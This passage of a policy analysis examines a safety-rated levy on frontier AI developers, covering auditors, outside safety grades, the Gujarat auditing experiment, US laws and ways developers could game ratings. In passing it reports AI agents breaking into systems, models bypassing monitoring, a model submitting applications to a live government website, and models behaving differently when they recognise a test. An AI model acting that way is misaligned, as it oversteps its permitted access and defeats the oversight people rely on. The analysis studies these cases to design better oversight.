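Levy revenue could fund subsidies for AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses an economic model to compare two policies. Audits and fines increase safety spending but reduce profits, and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both safety spending and profits, but the government has to pay for them. A refunded levy would take that money from developers with bad ratings instead. But the model assumes that firms are alike, so it does not show what happens when one firm is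 120 times the size of another.

Paying the best-rated developers may also improve safety less than paying others would. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers who disagree about how expensive safety is. Under some assumptions, a subsidy improves overall safety more if it goes to a developer that thinks safety is expensive than if it goes to one that thinks it is easy. The best-rated developers are more likely to be those that find safety easy.

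Developers might respond to refunds mainly by adding safeguards to finished models. *Diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (2014) found that larger savings on the net charge made plants more likely to install equipment that cleans exhaust gas, but not more likely to adopt other kinds of technology. The closest equivalent for AI is probably a filter that blocks dangerous answers. An assessor can check a filter more easily than changes to how a developer trains its models.

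The alternative is to spend the revenue outside the industry. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which proposes a tax on automation, notes that giving the revenue to displaced workers would not change a firm's incentive, because the firm pays the same tax on each automated task wherever the money goes. Likewise, if an AI levy paid for audits or public safety research, the large developer would keep its full $270 million incentive to improve.

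## Who could verify a developer's safety practice?

Independent auditors could verify much of a frontier developer's safety practice if the law gave them access to its records and systems. They could check its written policies, security and test results, but nobody has a reliable way to certify that a model is safe. An auditor that depends on the developer for income also has a reason to be lenient.

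### What an auditor could check

The table lists the checks from easiest to hardest.

| What the auditor checks | Access needed | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Published documents and the unredacted originals | Whether a policy exists, and who has the power to stop a release |
| Security controls | Systems, logs and permission to attempt a break-in | Whether the controls worked during the audit |
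| Test records | Raw results, the test code and the model | Whether the developer ran its tests and reported them honestly |
| Staffing | Payroll, computing budgets and private interviews | How many people work on safety, and whether managers listen to them |
| Whether a model is safe | The model with and without its safeguards, its training records and a lot of time | Only that the auditor did not find a particular danger |

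Reading a developer's policies requires little access and can expose gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades that the non-profit publishes twice a year, criticises Google DeepMind because it is unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Security is harder to judge from outside. Developers rarely publish what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute does not grade security. An auditor with access could test it by hiring specialists to try to steal a model.

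The auditor can check test records by repeating some of the tests. Suppose a developer submits 200 results, of which 10 are false. An auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has a 66% chance of catching at least one false result, and one who repeats 40 has a 90% chance. AI tests give slightly different results each time, so the auditor would also have to allow for normal variation.

Payroll records show how many people a developer employs on safety, but not whether they do useful work or can delay a launch. Auditors would need to interview staff without their managers present. The institute accepts that, even then, a company's safety culture is hard to measure.

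Testing can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If an auditor runs 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and sees no dangerous answer, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations would produce one. A model that handles 10 million conversations a day could still give almost 10,000 dangerous answers. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million conversations. Criminals also look for questions that get past the safeguards instead of choosing them at random.

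### How outside graders score AI companies

Several organisations already grade AI companies, mostly from public documents. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used company documents, press reports, the models' scores on standard safety tests, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded only their assigned areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to give each company a score between 0 and 4.3.

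| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D− |
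| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

The last two columns show two of the six areas. "Safety frameworks" covers companies' published plans for managing severe risks. "Current harms" covers their models' results on safety tests, their safeguards, and their record on incidents and military work. Meta scored higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on safety frameworks but lower than both on current harms. A levy based mainly on published plans would therefore have charged Meta less than the two Chinese companies, while one based on current harms would have charged it more.

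Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 short of a C+. A government using the index would do better to convert the scores directly into the risk multiplier from the previous section, with a score of 4.3 counting as 0 points and a score of 0 as 100. A developer with a standard charge of $300 million would then owe $283 million with Anthropic's score and $307 million with OpenAI's. If five experts graded an area and one of them lowered a grade by a full letter, the bill would rise by about $2 million. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often its experts disagree by that much.

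Some of the indicators would not suit a levy. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a government should not tax a company more for disagreeing with a petition. More seriously, the institute cannot verify companies' public statements and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also admits that it struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

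### Do the ratings agree, and do they predict incidents?

Agreement among the existing ratings would be weak evidence that they are right, because they share material. SaferAI, a non-profit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades in that area, though the institute's experts do the scoring. The institute also relies partly on AI Lab Watch, a site run by Zach Stein-Perlman, for its list of companies' safety research. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead measures how much companies disclose.

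Nobody appears to have shown that any of these scores predicts incidents. The best-known break-ins by AI models in 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-rated companies. This doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because both companies build unusually capable models and both searched their records and published what they found, whereas a company with an F may have had incidents it never noticed. But the grades also gave no warning of the break-ins, none of which was public when reviewers received their evidence on 3 June.

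A proper test of the index would be slow because it covers only nine companies, whereas the FDIC could check its bank ratings against hundreds of failures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. For now they are best treated as a measure of what companies disclose and promise, with some evidence about how their models behave.

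### Who could do the rating?

Someone with access to a developer's internal records could do better than an outside grader. There are four main candidates.

| Rater | Who pays | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary in Britain, under agreements with developers | Needs developers' goodwill to keep its access |
| Licensed private verifier | Usually the developer | Whatever the licence or contract provides | Wants the developer to hire it again |
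| Insurer's inspector | The developer, through its premium | A condition of the insurance | Little at stake above the policy's limit |
| Evaluator inside the company | Depends on the agreement | Continuous, but by invitation | Depends on the developer's invitation and works alongside its staff |

Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest of the government bodies. According to a Bloomberg column republished by Mint, it is the best-funded agency of its kind, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, roughly nine times its American counterpart's. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It has no commercial stake in the results. But it cannot compel a developer to cooperate or stop a release, and its staff work under strict non-disclosure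 agreements. To rate developers for a levy, it would need legal powers and permission to publish at least its conclusions. Its annual budget (roughly $90 million) is affordable by comparison with a levy, at less than a third of the standard charge on the large developer in the previous section.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private verifiers because Ball expects government regulators to adapt too slowly to the technology. Governments would authorise several competing bodies to check that developers met a high standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball also argues that regulators should assess companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly. This supports rating a developer's practices,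 which probably change more slowly than its models.

Developers would usually select and pay these verifiers, so Weil's objection to paid auditors applies to them too. He compares them with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, gave generous ratings to the companies paying them. Supporters reply that the government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would have much less need for private ones.

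Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has a good reputation even though manufacturers pay it to test their products. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want an honest test. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may have bought nothing from the developer, so they have no influence over it as customers. An insurer's inspector has more reason to be strict, but only about losses within the policy's limit.

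Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Evaluators who are there every day could notice a warning that a yearly audit would miss, but they could also come to see things as the company does. Amodei recommended METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. The Bloomberg columnist reports questions about METR's independence, without explaining them, and argues that the companies should not be the only ones choosing who oversees them. The evaluators would be in a stronger position if a government appointed them, as the NRC appoints its inspectors at American nuclear plants.

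### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly audits by private firms. The firms visit three times a year to measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors.

The rules were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

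Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 plants. At the other 233, which the researchers picked at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around.
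- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

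Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants in the old system without telling their auditors beforehand. The results for particulates (a form of air pollution) and for all pollutants together were:

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
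| Extra share of all readings that auditors put within the limit, compared with engineers | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have invented readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

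In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower where the auditors had been assigned (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated overall reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

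Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to improve and other plants very little reason. A risk-rated levy could avoid this weakness if each point on the rating changed the bill, because developers near the average would also save money by improving.

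Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system had benefits of about $7,300 and costs of about $1,300 per plant. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began. But it started at the same time for everyone, so something else could have caused the jump. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

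### Could the same system work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since a levy could fund it. The three hypothetical developers in the previous section would together owe $352.5 million at the standard rate. If each audit cost $10 million and a second team spent $2 million checking it, auditing all three would cost $36 million, about a tenth of the levy's revenue.

An audit of an AI developer would be harder to repeat than a measurement of a factory chimney, for which two engineers can expect similar answers. A second team could rerun the developer's tests or try again to break into its systems. But two auditors could honestly disagree about whether managers listen to their safety staff, so a difference between their reports would not show that one had been dishonest. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore depend only on the parts of the audit that a second team can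 repeat.

Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors than with a handful of developers. An auditor may need months to learn how a frontier developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping auditors in place for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. A government could assign each auditor for three years and bar it from selling other services to any developer. Otherwise an auditor might be lenient with one developer in the hope of consulting work from another.

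### What the laws require

As of late 2026, Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is the only American law that requires AI developers to undergo independent safety audits. The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

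The auditor has to check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Many of the law's requirements concern the developer's own safety plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* calls this plan a frontier AI framework and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An audit could therefore find that a developer followed its plan without establishing that the plan was good. Suppose one developer promises to test a model for 20 dangerous abilities and tests it for 18, while another promises to test for five and tests for all five. The second would have the cleaner audit, although the first did more testing. A risk-rated levy would require an auditor to compare developers against a common standard.

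The law's provisions on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That should be enough for an auditor to check the developer's policies and probably its test records. It is less clear whether the auditor could test a model directly.

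To protect the auditor's independence, the law also bars any financial tie to the developer except the audit fee, which must not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer still hires the auditor, so it can replace a strict one with a more lenient one, much as plants could in Gujarat. The public will see only a high-level summary, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* raises the question of who is qualified. An accounting firm knows how to conduct an audit but may know little about AI models, and most AI evaluators have the opposite problem.

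California's SB 813 took a voluntary approach similar to Ball's. As Weil describes it, a developer that met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general would gain protection from lawsuits. Those standards would determine what had to be checked. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed for that session, but there were later reports that it became law in September, so its final status is uncertain.

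California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and allowed people to report auditors' misconduct to that agency. It would not have required any developer to undergo an audit. Such a register would help a government run a levy, because the government needs to know which auditors it can assign.

Connecticut has approved a pilot in which the state may license up to five private verifiers. A developer with a verifier's certificate would have an advantage in court but could still lose. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. Weil thinks a short amendment could replace those verifiers with insurers. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that several bills in Congress would require independent audits but that none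 had become law by late 2026.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It cannot be enforced in court, so a signatory could refuse to show its auditor particular test results without breaking the law. A levy could not rely on such audits, because the companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to withhold them.

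## How would developers game the rating?

Developers could lower their levy without becoming safer by breaking the rules or exploiting gaps in them. Faking a test result is fraud, which inspections and fines can deter. Moving risky work to a company with a better rating may be legal, so the government can prevent it only by writing the levy's rules carefully. No government has yet based a levy on AI developers' safety, so most of the evidence on gaming comes from other industries.

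### Meeting the checklist but not its purpose

An inspector can easily see that a developer has a team to monitor its AI agents, but not whether the team would notice an agent breaking out. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, predicts that insured developers will favour "controls that are easy to display" over those that do more to reduce the hazard.

In the scorecard from the earlier example, the large developer saves $27 million a year by lowering its containment score from 60 to 20. If it does so by hiring a proper monitoring team for $10 million, it gains $17 million. If it instead spends $1 million on a token team that reads few logs and has no power to stop a test, and the inspector cannot tell the difference, it gains $26 million, which is $9 million more than it would gain with the proper team.

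The memo does not measure how often this happens, but cyber insurers have had the same trouble with their questionnaires. The memo suggests that independent testers rerun a sample of each developer's tests, and that regulators update the reporting form every year. An auditor could also test the monitoring team on an unannounced date by running an agent that tries to leave its test environment and timing how long the team takes to stop it.

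### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Volkswagen sold cars that met emissions limits only during the test. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for the American market. They realised they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and still make a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to cheat the test.

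American regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised that sequence and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In 2014 its engineers made the software better at recognising the test by having it check the steering wheel's angle. The company told regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

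Independent researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen then gave regulators false explanations for over 18 months before it confessed in September 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2017) estimated that the scandal cost the company about $21 billion, or more than $35,000 for each affected American car.

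Other carmakers probably cheated too. The ICCT, a research organisation that had commissioned the American road tests, later analysed test results for European diesel cars built before road testing began there in 2017. In 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, it found emissions that probably indicated cheating software. This is strong evidence of a widespread problem but not proof against each manufacturer.

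The regulators' mistake was to use one predictable test. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began screening for cheating software within a week of accusing Volkswagen, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The settlement also required Volkswagen to test cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had been used to detect its cheating. An AI rating has a similar problem, because AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

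### Tuning a model to known tests

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on the test questions. Two audits in 2026 show how easily this can happen, even unintentionally.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI released it in 2024, and developers widely used it to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised them to stop. OpenAI had questioned one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google about the problems. All three could reproduce the original solution or specific wording from some of them, so they must have seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

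Many of the problems were also badly marked. Engineers reviewed 138 of those that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a marking program that rejected correct answers over details that were not in the question.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some marking programs were too strict, while others passed incomplete work. A safety test that was too lenient in this way would give a dangerous model a good rating.

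Both tests measure programming skill, and the models probably saw the answers because the projects are public. Neither audit is evidence that developers cheated, but a levy would give them a reason to, since a better score would be worth money.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and auditors test its safeguards with 500 of them. If 400 of the 500 leak and the developer trains the model to refuse those, it will refuse all 400 and about 90 of the other 100, or 98% of the test. If each percentage point of failures adds 5 points to the developer's safeguards score, the score falls from 50 to 10. That cuts the large developer's levy by about $22 million a year, although criminals who phrase their requests differently will succeed as often as before.

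Auditors can counter this by writing new questions privately and using each set only once. They can also ask old and new questions together. A model that refuses 98% of the old questions but only 90% of the new ones was probably trained on the old ones. But private questions are expensive, and outsiders cannot check them for the kind of faults that OpenAI found.

### Keeping incidents quiet

Developers can lower an incident-based rating by not reporting incidents, much as some employers keep injuries off their records. Not reporting is usually legal in the United States. No general federal rule requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026). California requires some reports, but its officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according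 to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

The public therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal, although GovAI notes that some recent incidents came to light through independent researchers, government evaluators or the companies that AI agents had broken into. Developers know far more than they publish. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitoring or safeguards. Most were not public and not known to have caused tangible harm.

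Some disclosures might never have happened if they had cost the developer money. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website, because the practice version of the form had failed to load. The department said the model had not compromised its systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

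Even the lenient incident scale in the earlier example would discourage such reports. It charges the large developer about $6 million a year for a break-in that the developer finds and reports. The incident stays on the developer's record for three years, so reporting it costs about $18 million. If the developer hides the break-in and is caught, suppose it is charged at the rate for ignoring warnings, which is about $16 million a year, or $48 million over three years. If only 1 in 5 hidden break-ins comes to light, the expected cost of hiding one is less than $10 million, so the developer saves money by not reporting it.

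Lawsuits may have a similar effect. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and accused it of failing to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent incidents, but they may also decide it is safer to write less down.

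Aviation handles this problem by separating reports from punishment. Since 1975 American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before it shares the information. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it still waives the penalty for a person who reported it, under conditions set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

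- The violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

People use the scheme. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 in 2023, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. These figures do not show how much safer the reports have made flying, and some of the growth must come from an increase in flights.

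AI developers would need a modified version. There are too few of them for anonymity to work, since anyone who followed the news could guess whose model had filed the visa applications. They also have incidents so often that requiring a five-year clean record would exclude most of them. A better condition would be that the developer had not left the same failure unrepaired after an earlier incident. The protection from penalties would carry over more easily. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that European aviation law combines a duty to report with lenient treatment of those who do, so a government can have both.

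*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar safe harbour, with reduced penalties for developers that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and fix it. Serious cases and bad faith would not qualify. For a levy, this could mean no charge for an incident that a developer reports within ten days and repairs. The incident record would then be a weaker guide to which developer was more dangerous, but the assessor could still learn that by inspecting how each one contains its models.

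### How large must the penalty be?

A penalty deters fraud if the expected cost of cheating is at least as large as the gain. Suppose the large developer fakes its containment results and saves $27 million a year, and the chance that an inspector finds out is 1 in 5. If the developer has to repay the $27 million when it is caught, the fine on top must satisfy:

*chance of detection × fine ≥ chance of escape × saving*

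The fine must therefore be at least 0.8 × $27 million ÷ 0.2, or $108 million. With the repayment, a developer that is caught pays $135 million, five times what it saved.

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters | Total with repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $513 million | $540 million |
| 1 in 5 | $108 million | $135 million |
| 1 in 2 | $27 million | $54 million |
| 4 in 5 | $6.75 million | $33.75 million |

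These figures assume a 1 in 5 chance of detection each year. If that is instead the chance of ever being caught, a developer that cheats for five years saves $135 million and must face a total penalty of $675 million to be deterred. A smaller penalty is enough for a developer that could earn the same rating honestly with a $10 million monitoring team. It gains only $10 million by cheating, so a total of $50 million would deter it.

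Existing fines for AI developers are far below this. California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish how they assess severe risks, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a violation saved a developer $27 million, a $1 million fine on top of repaying that sum would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 96%.

Large penalties have failed when people did not expect to be caught. The Clean Air Act allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car when Volkswagen was selling its diesels. If cheating on emissions tests saved the company $5,000 a car, a fine that size should have deterred it at any chance of detection above about 1 in 7. Its managers presumably thought the chance was lower, or did not expect to pay the fine themselves. The Justice Department also charged six executives and employees personally, and a levy law could allow similar charges.

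Raising the chance of detection is therefore better than relying on huge fines, which also do more damage when an assessor wrongly accuses an honest developer. If each surprise inspection has an independent 1 in 5 chance of catching a cheat, four inspections a year have a 59% chance of catching one, and the necessary fine falls from $108 million to about $19 million. Real inspections would be less independent, because a trick that fools one inspector may fool the next.

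Employees who report cheating can raise the chance of detection further. According to prosecutors, Volkswagen engineers explained the software to senior managers in July 2012, 20 months before the researchers published their road-test results, and the managers encouraged them to keep hiding it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. On a $135 million penalty, that would be $13.5 million to $40.5 million, enough to compensate most people for a lost career.

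### Moving risky work out of the rated company

A developer could put its riskiest research into an affiliate with little revenue. Suppose the large developer, with $60 billion of revenue and the worst rating, owes $450 million. It moves that research to an affiliate with $0.5 billion of revenue, and the rest of the group then earns the best rating. The affiliate pays $3.75 million and the rest pays $178.5 million, so the group saves about $268 million while doing the same work.

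Developers could move dangerous work to an affiliate with a better rating, as American employers did with their payrolls until Congress made their unemployment insurance records follow the workers. An AI levy could rate the whole group together, using the score of its most dangerous part. That would not cover an independent contractor, so the law should also count work that a developer commissions or pays for. Work abroad is harder to inspect. The government could apply the highest multiplier to any site its auditors cannot enter, as long as the developer has sales in the country to tax. Taxing a company with no sales there would require an agreement between governments.

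Unreleased models need the same treatment, because the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were internal. A rating that began only at release would also encourage developers to keep their most dangerous models in-house for longer. In November 2026, advisers to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended independent safety testing throughout training and development as well as after release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

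### Choosing a lenient rater

Credit ratings are the best-known example of companies shopping for a favourable opinion. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. The finance economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that where Fitch took more of the market from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, those two agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure is weaker evidence of leniency, because Moody's also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall.

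Shopping for audits works even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors' scores for the same developer typically vary by 10 points either way around a true score of 41. A developer that commissions three audits and submits the lowest score will, on average, understate its score by about 8.5 points. That saves the large developer about $23 million a year.

The government can prevent developers from choosing lenient auditors by assigning the auditors itself, as researchers did with polluting factories in Gujarat. If developers keep the choice, they should at least have to submit every audit they commission, so that the assessor can average them. Newsom has signed California's SB 813, on private verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A register helps to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't stop a developer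 from picking the most lenient auditor on it.

### Lobbying over the criteria

The companies that pay the levy will know most about how to measure AI safety, so officials will need their advice. OpenAI's first audit shows how that advice could be slanted without being false. Its engineers looked for marking faults in problems that its model often failed, where corrections would tend to raise scores. They did not check whether the tests were too easy on problems that the model usually solved. OpenAI had good reason to start with the failures, and it looked for both kinds of fault in its second audit. But a developer that paid a levy based on its score would gain by reporting only the faults that raised its levy.

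Europe's response to the diesel scandal shows the value of changing the criteria and the pressure to weaken them. Under the old rules, according to the ICCT, carmakers could run the test themselves and choose which car to test, usually a carefully prepared prototype. European governments agreed to add road tests, but the car industry lobbied for generous margins above the legal limit. From 2017, new diesel models could emit up to 2.1 times the limit on the road, and this was due to fall to 1.5 times in 2020.

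The change still worked fairly well. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), using roadside measurements of cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023, credits the road tests with finally bringing diesel emissions into line with the rules. But roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow showed that most of the newer diesels still exceeded their limits, though they were much cleaner than older ones.

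Newsom's advisers want the state to set the baseline standards that AI companies must meet, instead of leaving each company to write its own. Companies would still lobby over the standards, but outsiders could take part in the argument. The government could also fix what the rating covers for several years, so that developers can plan their spending, and change the individual tests every year without notice. Developers would then know that auditors will try to steal a model, but not how or when.

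## Would a risk-rated levy favour the largest developers?

A risk-rated levy would probably favour the largest developers, though only slightly among companies that can already afford to train frontier models. The largest developers would pay the most in levies, but an audit may cost a small developer nearly as much as it costs a large one, and a large developer can more easily pay for the precautions that earn a good rating.

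In the earlier example, the standard charge is 0.5% of revenue. The large developer, with $60 billion of revenue and the best rating, pays $180 million. The small one, with $0.5 billion of revenue and the worst rating, pays $3.75 million. The large developer therefore pays 48 times as much, but a smaller share of its revenue (0.3% against 0.75%).

### When is an audit worth paying for?

Suppose a yearly audit costs $3 million, and a developer that refuses one gets the worst rating. The small developer can save at most $2.25 million by earning the best rating, so the audit would leave it $750,000 worse off, even if it were already as careful as the safest developer in the industry. If it therefore refused the audit, the levy would give it no reason to take precautions, and the government would learn nothing about its safety.

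The revenue at which the audit starts to pay is:

*break-even revenue = (audit cost + cost of new precautions) ÷ (standard rate × fall in the multiplier)*

| Audit cost | New precautions needed | Fall in the multiplier | Break-even revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | none | 1.5 to 0.6 | $667 million |
| $3 million | none | 1.5 to 1.0 | $1.2 billion |
| $3 million | $10 million | 1.5 to 0.6 | $2.9 billion |
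| $10 million | $10 million | 1.5 to 0.6 | $4.4 billion |

In every row, the middle developer, with $10 billion of revenue, would gain from an audit and the small one would not. Doubling the standard rate would halve each break-even figure but would also double everyone's levy.

If the law made the audit compulsory, the small developer would pay $3 million for it whatever precautions it took, which is more than its standard levy of $2.5 million. It would at least have a reason to adopt precautions that cost less than $2.25 million. The same audit would cost the large developer 0.005% of its revenue.

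A company with little revenue may still spend heavily on training. If the levy applied to the larger of revenue and development spending, a good rating could save the small developer enough to pay for the audit, provided it spent $3 billion a year on development, as in the earlier example. But its standard charge would be 3% of its revenue, while an established developer that earned more than it spent would still pay 0.5%.

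### Why large developers would find good ratings easier to earn

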